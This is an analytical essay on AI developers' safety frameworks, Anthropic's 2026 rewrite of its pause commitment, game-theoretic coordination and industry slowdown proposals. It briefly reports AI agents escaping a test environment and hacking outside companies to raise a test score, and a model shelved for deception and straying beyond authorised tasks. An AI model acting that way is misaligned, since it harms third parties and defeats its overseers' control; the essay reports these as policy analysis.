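3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This is a weak deterrent. A careless rival might lose its head start if OpenAI sped up too, but would face little extra danger, because OpenAI may relax its precautions only where that adds little risk. The clause mainly lets OpenAI drop precautions that no longer achieve much.

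Google DeepMind had adopted broader language in February 2025. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, sets thresholds that depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model no longer does that once a rival's model can help with the same attack.

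### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, looked much firmer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

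Anthropic's policy had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had always been conditional in principle.

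Many people had understood the commitments differently. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), along with a partial admission from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. Thomas wrote that the policy's early text and many staff statements had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they later proved, and that this reflected poor judgement.

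### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

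Cost was the other reason. Anthropic reported in its announcement of the new version (2026) that it had put its current safeguards, known as ASL-3, in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The next levels could be impossible for one company to reach alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model from theft by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

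Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every developer should do. The table gives the main examples.

| If AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
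| Help well-resourced teams develop new ones | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for attackers with more money and expertise |
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log critical development work and test its models' behaviour | Make the same argument for leading states and the developer's own staff, and show that the AI itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

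Under the security recommendations, a developer should protect its models against the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, but members of the regime need not treat one another as threats. Each powerful member that joins could therefore reduce what the others have to spend on security. This is an unusual reason for compliance to become cheaper as it spreads, and it would give the norm a critical mass even without fines, but only if the members include the states most able to steal a model.

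Anthropic also began publishing risk reports every three to six months and a "roadmap" of public but nonbinding safety goals. By April 2026 it had met two of them, including the launch of its security research projects, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met a third in October, almost three months early. For that goal, it built an automated system that had to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. These goals evidently lead to useful work, but Anthropic chose them to be achievable, and none of the three required it to hold back a model.

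### The commitments in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy, which lists what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors, still allows for a delay. Its two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A relevant rival is one that has such a model or will soon have one. The next table compares the two promises with the earlier policy.

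| Situation | Before February 2026 | Under Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Adequate safeguards or a pause | Show that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Adequate safeguards or a pause | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A relevant rival lacks strong safeguards | Could lower its own if the added risk was small | No promise to delay |
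| Anthropic can't tell what rivals are doing | Adequate safeguards or a pause | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard a competitor has introduced, if it can do so at a similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do this.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't follow. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The last row of the table, which covers cases where Anthropic lacks information, may therefore matter most. The old policy required caution in those cases, and the new one leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI's clause has the opposite default to Anthropic's new policy, since OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it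 can relax its own safeguards.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such circumstances. The three competitor commitments have not changed. Anthropic's page on the policy (2026), last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current.

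But Anthropic did change the definition of a highly capable model, which determines when its promises to delay apply. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, either the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress must double for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if models used to become nine times as good each year by some measure, they would now have to become 81 times as good in a year. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. A slowdown in other sources of progress could therefore delay the point at which the promises apply, however much of the research AI was doing.

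### Anthropic's verdict on the race to the top

Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. In February 2026 it judged that this had partly worked. The policy had pushed Anthropic's staff to develop better filters against misuse, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and some companies had added comparable filters for biological risks. California, New York and the European Union had then begun to require frameworks by law.

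Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had meanwhile moved slowly and turned their attention to economic growth and competitiveness.

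The successes were mostly documents and safeguards that a company could take on alone. Anthropic's claim to have inspired other frameworks is plausible, but the summit deadlines explain much of their timing. The parts of the plan that failed required rivals or governments to accept larger burdens.

Anthropic's chief executive still defends the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. After a few recruits had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that neglects the practice loses recruits, so the example works by changing rivals' payoffs. But Amodei gives no figures, and the loss would have to be very large to make a company delay its best model.

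### The argument over dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that a company should avoid rigid commitments unless it is confident they will turn out well. He had hoped for strong public support for slowing AI down, but it did not appear. In his view, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire. He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

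That last argument is weaker than it looks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player also gains by defecting when the other contributes, so we would expect some companies to exploit a pause. Karnofsky's point makes more sense as a claim about preferences. If some companies would rather race than have everyone slow down, a general slowdown would not benefit everyone, and those companies would reject even a perfectly enforced agreement.

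Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have given the company an incentive to find that its models added little risk. The old policy had a similar flaw, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

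Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later. But he objects that people had chosen jobs and decided whether to support Anthropic partly because of the promise, and that abandoning it makes future agreements harder, among companies and with governments. He would now call the company's statements intentions rather than commitments. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, but that Anthropic should still answer for breaking it. The Future of Life Institute has called on Anthropic to reverse the change.

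The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested, since hardly anyone in this exchange wanted Anthropic to pause only because it had promised to. They disagree mainly about how much harm breaking a promise does, which depends on whether anyone needs to believe later promises.

### Did a committed minority give way?

One reading of the rewrite is that the industry's most committed developer gave up because its rivals would not follow, leaving defection locked in. Anthropic's own explanation partly supports this. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

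However, Anthropic never paused development under the old policy, so its rivals had no pause to respond to. It also did not behave like the committed players in the models, who contribute however heavy the burden. It accepted the burden of its ASL-3 safeguards and kept them after February 2026, but declined in advance to bear the much heavier burden of the next level alone. A company that simply weighed burdens against benefits would do the same.

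Lock-in would also require that the demanding safeguards sustain themselves once everyone had adopted them. Nobody has shown this for protection against the most capable states, and if RAND is right, no group of companies could provide that protection without government help. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that unilateral promises weaken as they become more expensive to keep, but poor evidence of hysteresis.

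### Could the conditional promise work better?

The more hopeful reading is that Anthropic's new promise gives its rivals a reason to comply, which the old one did not. The public goods game shows how this could work. Suppose each of six developers gets back 0.8 tokens for every token that any of them contributes. If Anthropic contributes regardless, each rival loses 0.2 tokens for every token it contributes, whatever the others do.

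Now suppose Anthropic contributes only if all five rivals do. When four rivals are contributing, the fifth adds two tokens to the pot by joining, its own and Anthropic's, so it gives up 1 token and gets back 1.6. Once all six contribute, a rival that stops also ends Anthropic's contribution, so it loses more than it saves. One conditional developer is therefore enough to make general compliance a second stable state.

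| Rivals already contributing | A further rival's gain if Anthropic always contributes | A further rival's gain if Anthropic waits for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The conditional promise could help hold an agreement together, but it does nothing to get the first four rivals to contribute, so something else would have to bring the agreement about. In this game, the industry can get locked into defection only after Anthropic's promise becomes conditional, because before that there was no self-sustaining compliance that it could fail to reach.

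Appendix A is close to this all-or-nothing rule, because a single relevant rival without strong safeguards releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. If each of five rivals has an 80% chance of having such safeguards, the chance that they all do is 33%, compared with 64% for two rivals. Anthropic's promise is therefore more likely to take effect if few companies are close to building a highly capable model.

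When Anthropic is ahead, its promise resembles the strategy of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing leader, who slows down until the rival catches up. Anthropic gives up at most its lead. But its duty to delay ends even if the rival that catches up is careless, so the promise rewards rivals for speed as much as for safety.

A rival would also have to believe that Anthropic would keep its word. Anthropic has just rewritten one promise before keeping it became a burden, and it can rewrite this one too. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state probably could not enforce Appendix A. Karnofsky regards the appendix as a signal of intentions and says it was never meant to solve the coordination problem.

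### What rivals did next

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding risk reports or roadmaps. Many of those companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If their compliance had depended on Anthropic's example, we would expect them to have begun dropping their own conditions for pausing soon after February 2026.

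In the following months, the Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks at five major developers, but Axios described AI companies as retreating from their safety pledges. Both can be true, since a company can describe its tests in more detail while promising less about what it will do with the results.

This does not look like a sudden collapse, but it is a poor test of the voluntary norm because California law now required large developers to have a framework. The law still let them remove a promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their policies conditional about a year before Anthropic rewrote its own, so they can't have been following Anthropic.

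A retreat would show up most clearly in the demanding provisions, which set conditions for halting a release or development. If fewer frameworks included these conditions while the number of frameworks stayed at twelve, the industry would be keeping the part of the norm that the law requires and giving up the part that costs the most. Even then, the decline could be due to Anthropic's example, to the rising cost of safeguards, which affects every developer at the same time, or to both.

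### Whether anyone can observe the conditions

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that every relevant competitor is careful. Karnofsky concedes that companies know little about one another's safeguards or about models that rivals use only internally. Anthropic has had trouble establishing whether even its own models meet the definition.

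On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had reached the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The filing does not specify which future models it meant or when they would arrive, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, one of the conditions in Appendix A.

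The earlier evidence was just as close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If experts with access to a company's private data disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, a rival without that access has little hope of knowing.

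Competition makes it harder for developers to check on one another. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material included forecasts for future models, and rivals would need those forecasts to judge whether Anthropic's promise applied. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress can undo pacing even when both firms prefer it. The difficulty of checking on rivals also helps keep OpenAI's safeguards in place, because its clause requires the company to maintain them if it can't confirm that a rival is careless.

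A developer can show restraint without a binding promise. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In early December it was too soon to know how long the pause would last, how much it would cost, or whether any rival would do the same.

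## Proposals to slow down together and the White House Accord, July to December 2026

Anthropic's pause followed four months in which many people in the industry called for AI companies to slow down together. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, partly because rivals might go ahead without it. A joint slowdown would remove that worry only if each company trusted the others to keep to it.

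### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by CNN). Automated AI development means using AI to build more advanced AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives an early count of the signatures. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

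In June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on an internal test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

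The employees asked only for the means to slow AI down if it ever became necessary, although CNN described their letter as a call to slow it down. The limited request made the letter easy to sign. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less sympathetic, complaining on the day his chief scientist signed that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

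### Nine hours in September

Amodei (2026) went further on Saturday 12 September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that he feared a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

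He thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
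2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Such evaluators make it harder to race in secret, so they could help sustain a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing can both be equilibria.

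Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Washington time. Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The sequence looks like Granovetter's crowd, in which each person who joins makes it easier for the next to join.

But Altman, at least, needed little persuading. OpenAI had endorsed pacing in July, and the day before the essay appeared, Altman had told Fortune that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. All four men also faced the same political pressure. Congressional elections were less than two months away, legislators wanted to be seen acting on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the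 industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the four endorsements might have come without a committed minority.

### What the White House Accord requires

Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the next agreement. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September. Zuckerberg discussed it there with House Speaker Mike Johnson, then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

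On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists Musk's company as xAI, while *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) lists it as SpaceX. Both names refer to the same signatory because xAI had become part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

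The Accord's text is under 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It describes four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out in detail. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced the dates in the last column.

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
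|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
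| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the Accord does not set a maximum level of risk or limit how fast they may develop AI, which was the subject of both the letter and Amodei's essay. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes similarly prescribed management practices without limiting emissions. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor can confirm that the company meets them without showing that its models are safe.

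Still, the audits could be an improvement. SaferAI's assessment had found the existing safety frameworks weak on internal audits, and weaker on letting outside evaluators report without interference. The Accord addresses the first weakness more clearly than the second, because the external auditor reports to the company's own board. It also does not require companies to share audit results with rivals, whereas at INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, every other chief executive learned of a bad grade.

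### Penalties and outsiders

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. An administration task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on the December deadlines with the companies. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

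A company that breaks its word could still lose public trust, or the goodwill of an administration that controls chip exports. California could also fine it if it had written the commitment into its safety framework. None of this is likely to outweigh the cost of delaying a major model. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

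Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the Accord, but their companies did not sign. The six signatories may have deepened their commitments, but the Accord brought no new company into the safety norm, because all six had already published safety frameworks. Six of the twelve developers with frameworks did not sign.

No Chinese developer signed either. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not limit development. On the day of the signing, Trump said there was little reason to cooperate further because the United States was ahead.

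Amodei's plan calls for an extra year or two, but he also writes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead were six months, then by his reasoning they could gain at most six months unless Chinese developers slowed down too. A critical coalition for a longer slowdown would therefore have to include Chinese developers, however many American companies joined.

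### What employees can withhold

A thousand employees are a small part of the industry's workforce, but they can put pressure on a company in ways its rivals cannot. They can refuse to work on a model, leave, or tell outsiders what they know as far as the law and their contracts allow.

Suppose a company would save $20 million by skipping safety tests, and each senior researcher who resigned in protest would cost it $2 million in delays and recruitment. If one resigned, the company would still gain $18 million by skipping the tests. If eleven resigned, it would lose $2 million. The researchers therefore also face a stag hunt. Someone who resigns alone gives up a job without changing the company's decision, but eleven who are willing to resign together may not have to leave. The number needed depends on how hard the researchers are to replace and has little to do with their share of the staff.

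The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did not threaten to do any of this. Most probably risked little by signing, since their bosses had often signed too. In that sense they were not a committed minority. But the letter showed each of them that more than a thousand colleagues shared their concern, which people need to know if they will act only when enough others do.

The events of October may have had the opposite effect. On the 9th, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication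 with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up either way. The three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. If the first few people to speak up become even slightly more reluctant, the colleagues who were waiting for them may stay silent too, as in Granovetter's crowd. The dispute also matters for Amodei's first step, because evaluators who work inside a company learn much of what they know from its staff and will learn less if the staff are unsure what they may say.

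Employees were still concerned in November. On the 24th, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

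Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The timing is suggestive, and this is probably the best candidate for a case of employees changing a company's behavior. However, Axios also reported that both companies' unreleased models had been hard to control in internal tests. Managers saw those results too and may have reached the same conclusion without pressure from employees.

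### Endorsements and costly conduct

If a committed minority had tipped the industry, rivals should have started taking expensive steps they would not otherwise have taken. The following table lists the main candidates.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did | Why the evidence is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | OpenAI | Ruled out a public share offering that year | Altman announced it before he could respond to Amodei's essay |
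| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised access to outside evaluators, who have since begun work | Anthropic was leading, so this is not a rival's response |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had failed OpenAI's own tests |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Said that it sometimes chose not to train a model | Altman did not say which model, or when |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Paused general release of new advanced models | The length and cost are unknown |
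| 3 December | All six signatories | Agreed to hire auditors | The deadline has not passed |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the clearest case of restraint by a rival. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

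Shelving a finished model is expensive, and a safety norm should require it. But OpenAI had strong reasons to do it whatever its rivals did. Its agents had hacked other companies two months earlier, and another incident could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. In the public goods game's terms, OpenAI may have got back more than it gave up. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

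Postponing the share offering may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On the day of the Accord, the company presented a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Two days after Amodei's essay, Cheng (2026) had already pointed out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up.

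Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the slowdown, but the known delays are all at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies had the most public worries about their own models and the most outspoken employees. So the record up to early December fits a simpler account than tipping. The July hacking incident frightened the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear utilities, and the companies with the most to lose from another incident became more careful. The approaching elections then made public agreement useful to everyone.

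The election cannot explain everything, because the companies accepted the December deadlines a month after the vote. But the threat of legislation remained. In October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders as preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. A company that expects stricter laws has reason to show that it can regulate itself, even if it doesn't care what its rivals do.

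Zuckerberg is the hardest person to fit into this account. He mocked his rivals' fears in July and wrote a safety accord for the whole industry in September. A late convert might behave this way once enough others had moved, but an executive who wanted to avoid a slowdown would also have had good reason to offer the president something milder. Zuckerberg told reporters the Accord was only "a start", and Amodei used the same words, though they may have had different next steps in mind.

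### Who would gain from a joint slowdown

In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

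David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. He had made the same charge in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. He also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up.

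Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related worry from the opposite political direction. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation to change companies' incentives. But he points out that Amodei, who is proposing the rules, runs the company that is winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay gives the critics some support, since he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

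Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the rule. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and each must wait 90 days once its models reach a certain level. The rival catches up while the leader waits, but then the rival must wait too, and the leader regains the same three-month lead. Risk assessments and audits are different because they cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue. California's safety law deals with this by exempting smaller developers from its framework requirement, and a federal law could do the same.

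A company that takes up Sacks's dare and slows down alone, at a real sacrifice, is probably sincere, and Anthropic's pause will count in its favour if it lasts. But a company that refuses may be sincere too, because in a prisoner's dilemma every player can want a rule that binds them all and still do best by defecting until there is one. Rivals could also break antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to release products more slowly, so a company that wanted a joint slowdown for honest reasons would have to ask the government for help, just as one seeking protection from competitors would.
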